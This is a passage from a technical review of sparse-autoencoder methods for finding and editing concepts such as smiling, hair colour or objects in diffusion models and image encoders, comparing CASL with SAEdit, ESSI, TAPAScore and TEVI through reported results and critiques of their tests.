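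where $m_i$ is this highest value and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A dimension that rises from 1 to 2 has a ratio of about 2, while one that rises from 0.01 to 2 has a ratio of about 200. The ratio therefore favours dimensions that were almost absent before, which CASL's edit could hardly use. Kamenetsky and colleagues keep the dimensions above a threshold, repeat this for 100 pairs of prompts and extract the main direction that the pairs share. They then add it to the code of one word, so that only the woman in a group laughs, for instance.

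The researchers tested SAEdit on 63 generated pictures, changing attributes such as smiling, age, curly hair, beards and baldness. They used LPIPS to measure how much each picture changed, and a question-answering model to measure how well the result matched the new description. In a study with 390 paired comparisons, people preferred SAEdit overall to each of four alternatives, by margins of 70% to 93%. The margins were smaller for preserving the original picture, at 59% to 73%. The researchers note that removing a few dimensions by hand sometimes makes an edit cleaner, so the automatic selection can include dimensions unrelated to the attribute.

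Edits of this kind test the text encoder. If a sparse dimension of T5's output stands for "smiling", this shows how T5 represents the word. The image network receives the altered vectors as it would those from a different prompt, and it could produce the smile through any internal process. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that the diffusion model "serves merely as a renderer". They got similar edits when they applied the same directions to two image models, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, as expected if the directions belong to the encoder that the models share. The face models in CASL's main tests have no text encoder, so they must represent smiles in some other way.

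Even a clean change to the text can lead the image network to change other attributes. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to a woman, the model drew a man. The direction may have contained some "man" as well as "beard", or the image network may have linked the two because its training data contained few women with beards. Encoding the edited vectors again and checking the dimensions that respond to "man" would help distinguish these explanations, which can't be told apart from the picture alone.

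### Dimensions reserved for a concept before training

Researchers can also reserve dimensions for a concept in advance instead of searching for one that matches it. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues do this for the prompt vectors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026). They wrote roughly 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes, a boat and a cup of coffee, and gave each concept ten dimensions of its own. These dimensions are zero when a prompt lacks the concept and otherwise take ten learned values, which are the same in every prompt that contains it.

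The method has no encoder, only a decoder that learns to rebuild the prompt vectors. Because the ten values never vary, the ten dimensions always add the same vector to the result:

$$\hat x = \sum_{k \in S} v_k, \qquad v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{10} \sigma(y_{j,k})\,w_{j,k}$$

Here $S$ is the set of concepts in the prompt, $y_{j,k}$ are the learned values for concept $k$, $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, and $w_{j,k}$ are the matching decoder columns. So in practice each concept has one direction, $v_k$, and changing brown hair to blond means subtracting the vector for brown hair and adding the one for blond. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that more dimensions per concept could separate concepts more finely, but in this version a single direction can represent anything the extra dimensions can.

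The method amounts to a regression that estimates how much each concept contributes to the prompt's vectors. If blond hair and blue eyes often appear together, averaging labelled examples of blond hair will include some blue eyes. A regression can separate the two as long as some prompts have one without the other.

El Harzli and colleagues tested hair-colour swaps in scenes where the training prompts never combined blond hair with blue eyes. They found the right hair colour in all of the more than 50 pictures they checked. With no failures in 50 pictures, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. They acknowledge that the edits sometimes change other parts of the picture, but they did not measure these side effects.

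Each dimension is certain to correspond to its concept here because the researchers defined it that way. This is useful for control, but it does not show that Stable Diffusion or its text encoder already had a separate representation of blond hair. The method also has no encoder of its own, so it cannot test whether the dimensions activate when a new prompt contains the concept. El Harzli and colleagues cite CASL as a related supervised method, along with SAEmnesia, a 2025 method that can erase a concept from a diffusion model by setting one unit to zero.

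Fraser and Wielopolski (2026), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reserve directions for chosen concepts while training the network. They label fewer than 0.1% of the examples for each chosen concept, and a term in the loss pulls those examples towards a fixed direction. Other concepts can settle anywhere else. After training, they can suppress a concept by removing the part of an activation along its direction, or delete it permanently by removing the matching weights. This kind of removal test, which CASL lacks, eliminated the chosen concepts with little effect on unrelated ones.

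The experiments in *Sparse Concept Anchoring* use small networks that compress and rebuild colours, a much simpler task than drawing faces. A colour such as red also has a precise definition, unlike a label such as Young. Using the method on faces would require training a new diffusion model. A successful removal would show that the new model relies on the reserved direction, but it would not show how existing models draw smiles.

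### Supervision, sparsity or both

Shi and colleagues compare supervision and sparsity most directly. They edited either ordinary bottleneck neurons or dimensions of the sparse code, and chose them either by how active they were or by using gender labels. Without an edit, the gender imbalance was 0.226.

| Edited units | Chosen by | Gender imbalance | Similarity to unedited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
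| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| Neurons | Labels | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| Sparse dimensions | Activation | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Sparse dimensions | Labels | 0.002 | 0.948 |

In this experiment, labels determined whether the edit had the intended effect, and the sparse code helped preserve the rest of the picture. Editing the most active sparse dimensions kept the pictures similar but made the gender balance worse. Editing labelled neurons improved the balance but changed the pictures more than editing labelled sparse dimensions did. These results support using labels and a sparse code together, but only for one attribute in one model. The edits also changed gender by different amounts, and a single whole-picture similarity score can't show which attributes changed.

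Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison for prompts. They added an attribute's direction either after passing it through the sparse code or as the raw vector from the text encoder. The sparse version raised average identity similarity from 0.502 to 0.698 and the average rating from 3.99 to 4.20. Sparsity may not be the only reason, because the sparse edit also leaves out the autoencoder's offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which is the same for all prompts. The raw vector includes whatever the prompts have in common, and adding that could change the picture in ways unrelated to smiling. Subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the raw vector before adding it would show how much of the sparse version's advantage remains without the offset.

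The corrected directions of Haas and colleagues suggest that precise edits do not require sparsity. Correction greatly reduced side effects because the researchers specified what should stay the same as well as what should change. CASL's supervision is weaker in this respect, since its loss includes only the target attribute. A fair test would compare a corrected h-space direction with CASL's top dimension on the same faces, at equal changes in the Smiling score. If the dense direction had equally few side effects, CASL's precision would no longer be evidence that the model has a separate dimension for smiling.

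## Tests outside the original face experiments

He and colleagues also applied CASL to photographs of churches and dogs. Since then, Baker has rebuilt the method for everyday objects, and other researchers have developed ways of testing sparse dimensions that CASL's evaluation did not use.

### Churches and dogs

He and colleagues edited the concepts Gothic, Red Brick, Snowy and Wooden in church images, and Angry, Sleepy, Smiling and Puppy in dog images. Each dataset has its own diffusion model, so each needed a new sparse autoencoder and new concept maps. Success on these datasets would support CASL as a procedure but would provide no evidence about the Smiling dimension in the face model.

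The researchers could not compute EPR because neither dataset has reliable labels for individual pictures, and they could not use ArcFace because it only recognises human faces. They were left with CLIP-Score, where higher is better, and LPIPS, where lower means less change. The table gives both scores for two of the church concepts.

| Method | Gothic: CLIP-Score | Gothic: LPIPS | Red Brick: CLIP-Score | Red Brick: LPIPS |
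|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.103 | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.198 |
| CASL | 0.172 | 0.247 | 0.203 | 0.251 |
| Asyrp | 0.158 | 0.302 | 0.174 | 0.310 |
| BoundaryDiffusion | 0.129 | 0.268 | 0.145 | 0.279 |
| Concept Slider | 0.167 | 0.256 | 0.183 | 0.276 |
| MasaCtrl | 0.193 | 0.332 | 0.196 | 0.338 |
| SwiftEdit | 0.184 | 0.315 | 0.211 | 0.327 |

CASL changes the pictures least, as measured by LPIPS, and its CLIP-Score ranks third of the six methods for one concept and second for the other. It beats Asyrp, BoundaryDiffusion and Concept Slider on both measures for both concepts. Weak edits can't explain this, because they would lower the CLIP-Score as well as LPIPS. However, the lead over Concept Slider on Gothic is tiny, and CLIP also supplied CASL's training signal.

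These scores don't measure what else an edit changed. A Gothic edit might also darken the sky or turn wood into stone. Two of the training phrases make such side effects likely. For Wooden, the pair is "Church" and "Wooden House", so the loss rewards making a church look like a house. For Snowy, the pair is "Church" and "snowy day", and the second phrase doesn't mention a church.

Researchers could supply the missing labels by hand. Labelling a few hundred pictures for style, material and weather would let them roughly count side effects and check whether the top-ranked dimension detects Gothic churches at all.

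### CASL with everyday objects

Baker compared CASL with four other ways of finding the sparse dimensions for a named concept, including Baker's own method, ESSI. The experiments use SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model that can generate an image in one denoising step, and 20 concepts such as cats, sandwiches and waterfalls. All five methods use the same sparse autoencoders, which have 5,120 dimensions.

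ESSI generates pictures of each object and uses a segmentation model to mark where the object is. It ranks each dimension by its share of the total activation inside the object's region, minus its share inside the regions of other objects. It then keeps the smallest number of top-ranked dimensions, up to 64, with which a linear classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy it gets from all of them. To insert the object into another picture, ESSI changes the activation to

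$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in I} \nu_i\, d_i$$

where $I$ is the set of selected dimensions, $\nu_i$ is the average activation of dimension $i$ over the autoencoder's training data, $d_i$ is its decoder column and $\alpha$ is the strength. The addition covers only the region of the object already in the picture, for example the bears that should become sandwiches. The other three rival methods insert objects the same way, while CASL applies its own formula to the whole picture with its top dimension.

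For insertion, Baker reports EPR with the other 19 objects as non-targets. For removal, Baker uses a classifier on pictures from 1,000 prompts, which combine the 20 objects with 50 artistic styles, to count how often the target object disappears and how often the other objects remain. FID compares the edited pictures with the unedited ones. The ranges in the table cover different ways of choosing the strength.

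| Method | Insertion EPR | Target removed | Other objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASL, layer before the bottleneck | 0.51–0.54 | 19–29% | 72–81% | 48–90 |
| CASL, bottleneck | 0.63–0.64 | 25–46% | 52–74% | 79–172 |
| Four other methods, layer before the bottleneck | 1.40–2.64 | 62–94% | 98–99.6% | 9–15 |

An EPR below 1 means that CASL's insertions changed the target's score less than they changed the other objects' scores on average. Its removals scored about the same as making no edit, which would remove 0% of the targets and keep nearly all the other objects, for an average of about 50% across the two shares. CASL's averages lie between 48.6% and 50.3%.

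Baker's results for single objects show two kinds of failure in the layer before the bottleneck. For 13 of the 20 objects, the insertion EPR is 0.000 and the removal edits hardly change the pictures. For the other seven, removal at the automatically chosen strength severely degrades the pictures, with FIDs above 200.

The zeros occur because CASL's edit does nothing where its dimension is inactive. For five objects, including cats and sandwiches, the removal FID is also 0.000 over all 1,000 prompts, 50 of which ask for the object. The dimension that CASL ranked first for cats was therefore practically inactive even in pictures of cats. Yet all four other methods inserted cats with an EPR above 5 using decoder columns from the same autoencoder, so the autoencoder had usable dimensions for cats that CASL's ranking missed.

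The optimiser may be partly responsible. Baker trained the concept map with Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Suppose that a dimension is active in just one training step. With Adam's usual settings, this single gradient $g$ eventually moves each entry of the dimension's column by about

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^k\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999^k}\;|g|} \approx 32\,\eta$$

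where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ counts the steps afterwards. The size of the gradient cancels out. A dimension that is active all the time moves by only about $\eta$ per step, and its steps partly cancel if different pictures pull in different directions. A few rare activations can thus produce a long column and a high rank. The same could have happened on faces if He and colleagues also used Adam for the concept map. But their edits visibly changed faces, so the dimensions they chose must have been active in many of them.

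### Possible excuses for the failure

The concept map may never have learned the objects. The CLIP loss can range from 0 to 2, and the largest reductions in Baker's search over training settings were 0.138 in the layer before the bottleneck and 0.171 in the bottleneck. The search covered 1, 2 and 10 denoising steps but not the 50 that CASL uses, and the largest reduction with 10 steps was 0.030. If the full map can't add a sandwich, a poor result from its top column is little evidence about sparse dimensions.

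Baker suggests that the change of model and subject may also have hurt CASL, but he wrongly describes the original experiments as using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used three DDPM-type models, each trained on the relevant kind of picture, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears only in some of the methods compared with CASL. The change was therefore larger than Baker describes. In a model trained on cropped portraits, the same position in the bottleneck usually covers the same part of the face, whereas a sandwich can be anywhere in the picture. SDXL-Turbo also follows a prompt, which still specifies bears when the edit is meant to replace them. The four other methods faced the same difficulties and still did much better than CASL.

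Part of the gap in insertion comes from the choice of layer. In the bottleneck, where CASL normally works, the other methods reached an EPR of only 0.71 to 1.13, not far above CASL's 0.63 to 0.64. The gap in removal is harder to explain. The other methods averaged 69–81% across the two removal scores, and CASL averaged about 49%.

The number of steps could matter for the seven objects whose pictures broke down, since one large push may do more damage than many small ones. But using more steps can't fix an edit that multiplies everything by zero. The subjects also differ. A smile alters a mouth that is already there, but inserting a cat into a picture of a flame requires a response that may be absent, and CASL's formula is unsuited to that task. This difference explains failures at removal less well, because the object is already in the picture.

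The experiment therefore doesn't refute the face results, but it shows that CASL can rank an irrelevant dimension first with no sign of error. A top rank for Smiling is thus not evidence that a dimension represents smiling. It would take little work to apply ESSI's ranking to CASL's own face autoencoder, using CelebA's labels, and check whether both methods choose the same dimension.

Xu and colleagues report better results for single dimensions in their D-Scope experiments. They tested 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red, each time adding one decoder column inside the object's region. In the best configuration, the edited region's match with the phrase improved 86% as much as it did with a dense direction computed from activations for the source and target pictures. The 86% is probably optimistic, because they tried several strengths and used the best one for each case, and because the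 same network, SigLIP 2, both selected the dimension and scored the result. Still, it shows that a single decoder column can produce much of the intended change without a separately trained direction.

### Changing the picture and watching the dimension

All of these experiments change a dimension and look at the picture. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They change one attribute in a picture and check whether the matching dimension changes. This test uses no learned edit direction, so it avoids the circularity objection to CASL.

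The first step matches dimensions to labels. Klotz and colleagues treat each dimension as simply on or off in each picture and compare this pattern with the labels. They score the agreement with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of pictures with the dimension on that have the attribute, and the recall $R$ is the share of pictures with the attribute in which the dimension is on. The simplest procedure picks the dimension with the highest $F_1$.

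Sometimes an attribute is split across several dimensions. Suppose four birds have striped breasts. Dimension A is on for the first two and dimension B for the other two. Dimension C is on for three of the four and for one plain bird. C has the best $F_1$ at 0.75, against 0.67 for A and B, but A and B together match the label perfectly. To find such groups, Klotz and colleagues developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. It selects one dimension, sets aside the labelled pictures that dimension covers, and looks for another to cover the rest. It stops when $F_1$ no longer improves or, by default, after three dimensions. The recommended version gives precision more weight than recall when choosing each dimension, so it would start with A or B.

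The second step uses pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For the attribute that the edit adds, the response in one pair is

$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i$$

where $I_{\text{add}}$ is the group of dimensions matched to that attribute, and $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ are 1 or 0 depending on whether dimension $i$ is on before and after the change. The response is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Klotz and colleagues compute $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the attribute that the edit removes. They average both over all pairs and take the difference:

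$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

For example, take ten pairs in which a plain breast becomes striped. If the "striped" dimensions switch on in six pairs and off in one, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" dimensions switch off in four pairs and on in one, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the TAPAScore is 0.8 out of a possible 2.

Klotz and colleagues made 2,933 such pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes from which an image editor removed one kind of object. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 dimensions on the outputs of two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. As a check, they repeated the test with an untrained autoencoder and with random activations, and the TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero both times. On one earlier interpretability metric, trained and untrained autoencoders scored almost the same, and on another the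 untrained one scored higher.

A good match with the labels did not always mean a good response. For one common autoencoder design trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, the match improved up to 2,048 dimensions, even after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the two measures diverged in a similar way at large sizes for three of the four designs. The effect was milder with DINOv2.

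One of their examples suggests why this happens. In an autoencoder with 2,048 dimensions, the dimension that best matched "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis-related pictures, not all of which visibly contained a ball. A dimension for tennis scenes can predict the label well but may stay active when the editor removes the ball.

CASL's default autoencoder has 65,536 dimensions, 16 times as many as the largest one in this experiment. The sizes are not directly comparable, because CASL trains on many positions per picture and some of the large bird autoencoders seem to have overfitted a small dataset. Still, He and colleagues judged their autoencoder's size by reconstruction and sparsity, and this kind of decline would not show up in either measure.

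### What a face version would need

A face version of the test would start with pairs of photographs of the same person, with and without a smile. An image editor could produce them, but CASL's own edits would be unsuitable because they act on the activations being tested. People would also have to check the pairs. In the everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object remained. For smiles, reviewers would need to accept pairs where the cheeks are also raised, but reject those where the person also has new make-up or looks younger.

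The experimenter would then add the same noise to both photographs, run the diffusion model on each and encode the two bottleneck activations. CASL's code has 64 positions per face, so a dimension could be slightly active somewhere in almost every face, and comparing its average activation would be more useful than recording whether it is on or off. The dimension should remain stable in pairs that differ only in glasses or hair colour. In a similar check, Klotz and colleagues found that dimensions matched to attributes they had not changed remained stable.

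Comparing images of the same person that differ in only one attribute would resolve an ambiguity in CASL's classification test. A dimension that predicts Blond Hair only by detecting women should hardly respond when only the hair colour changes. If CASL's top dimension for Smiling rises whenever the same person smiles and doesn't change otherwise, that would be strong evidence that it detects smiling. It would not show whether the diffusion model uses that dimension to draw smiles.

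### Removing the information

In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) test whether switching off a named dimension removes the information it is supposed to hold. They trained a small CLIP model on pictures of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, stroke thickness and two other properties. They built a sparse autoencoder with 26 dimensions, one for each value of these properties, such as "red" or "thickening". Before training the autoencoder, they fixed each decoder column to CLIP's text vector for the corresponding value, so every dimension had a name from the start.

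In one test, researchers masked a property by setting all its dimensions to zero and rebuilding the picture's vector from the remaining dimensions. They then tried to recover the property by finding the text vector closest to the rebuilt one.

| Property | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy when masked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke thickness | 92.9% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Swelling | 96.2% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
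| Fracture | 92.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Size | 99.7% | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Colour | 100.0% | 34.2% | 14.3% |

Masking removes nearly all the information about three properties, and the unmasked properties are still easy to recognise. But accuracy on colour stays at more than twice chance. The vectors have only 18 numbers, so the 26 decoder columns can't all be linearly independent, and the columns left after masking may partly rebuild a colour. More information could also survive in a form that doesn't resemble the text vectors, so a classifier newly trained on the masked vectors would be a stricter test.

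Mahajan and colleagues also let the autoencoder learn its own dimensions and trained a network to choose which ones to mask for a given caption. More information about most properties then remained after masking, with accuracies of 54% to 59% for all except colour. A similar mask on the values in CLIP's ordinary vectors had almost no effect. On natural photographs of two named objects, conditioning on one name moved the picture's vector closer to the correct object in 79.4% of cases with the sparse code and 55.6% without it. Sparse codes therefore make it easier to remove selected information, but the removal is incomplete.

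For faces, one could subtract the top Smiling dimension's contribution from the bottleneck and train a new classifier to detect smiles in what remains. The classifier would probably succeed, because CASL's classification test indicated that much of the information about smiling lies outside the top dimension. Removing more dimensions until accuracy approaches 50% would show how widely that information is spread.

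Even removing the smile completely at the bottleneck might leave it in the picture. Baker's automatic procedure for ESSI increases the removal strength until a linear classifier detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it originally detected it, or until the strength reaches a limit. At the resulting strengths, the object still appeared in 32% of the finished pictures. Baker notes that later layers and the prompt can restore it. In a face model without a prompt, the skip connections could restore the smile.
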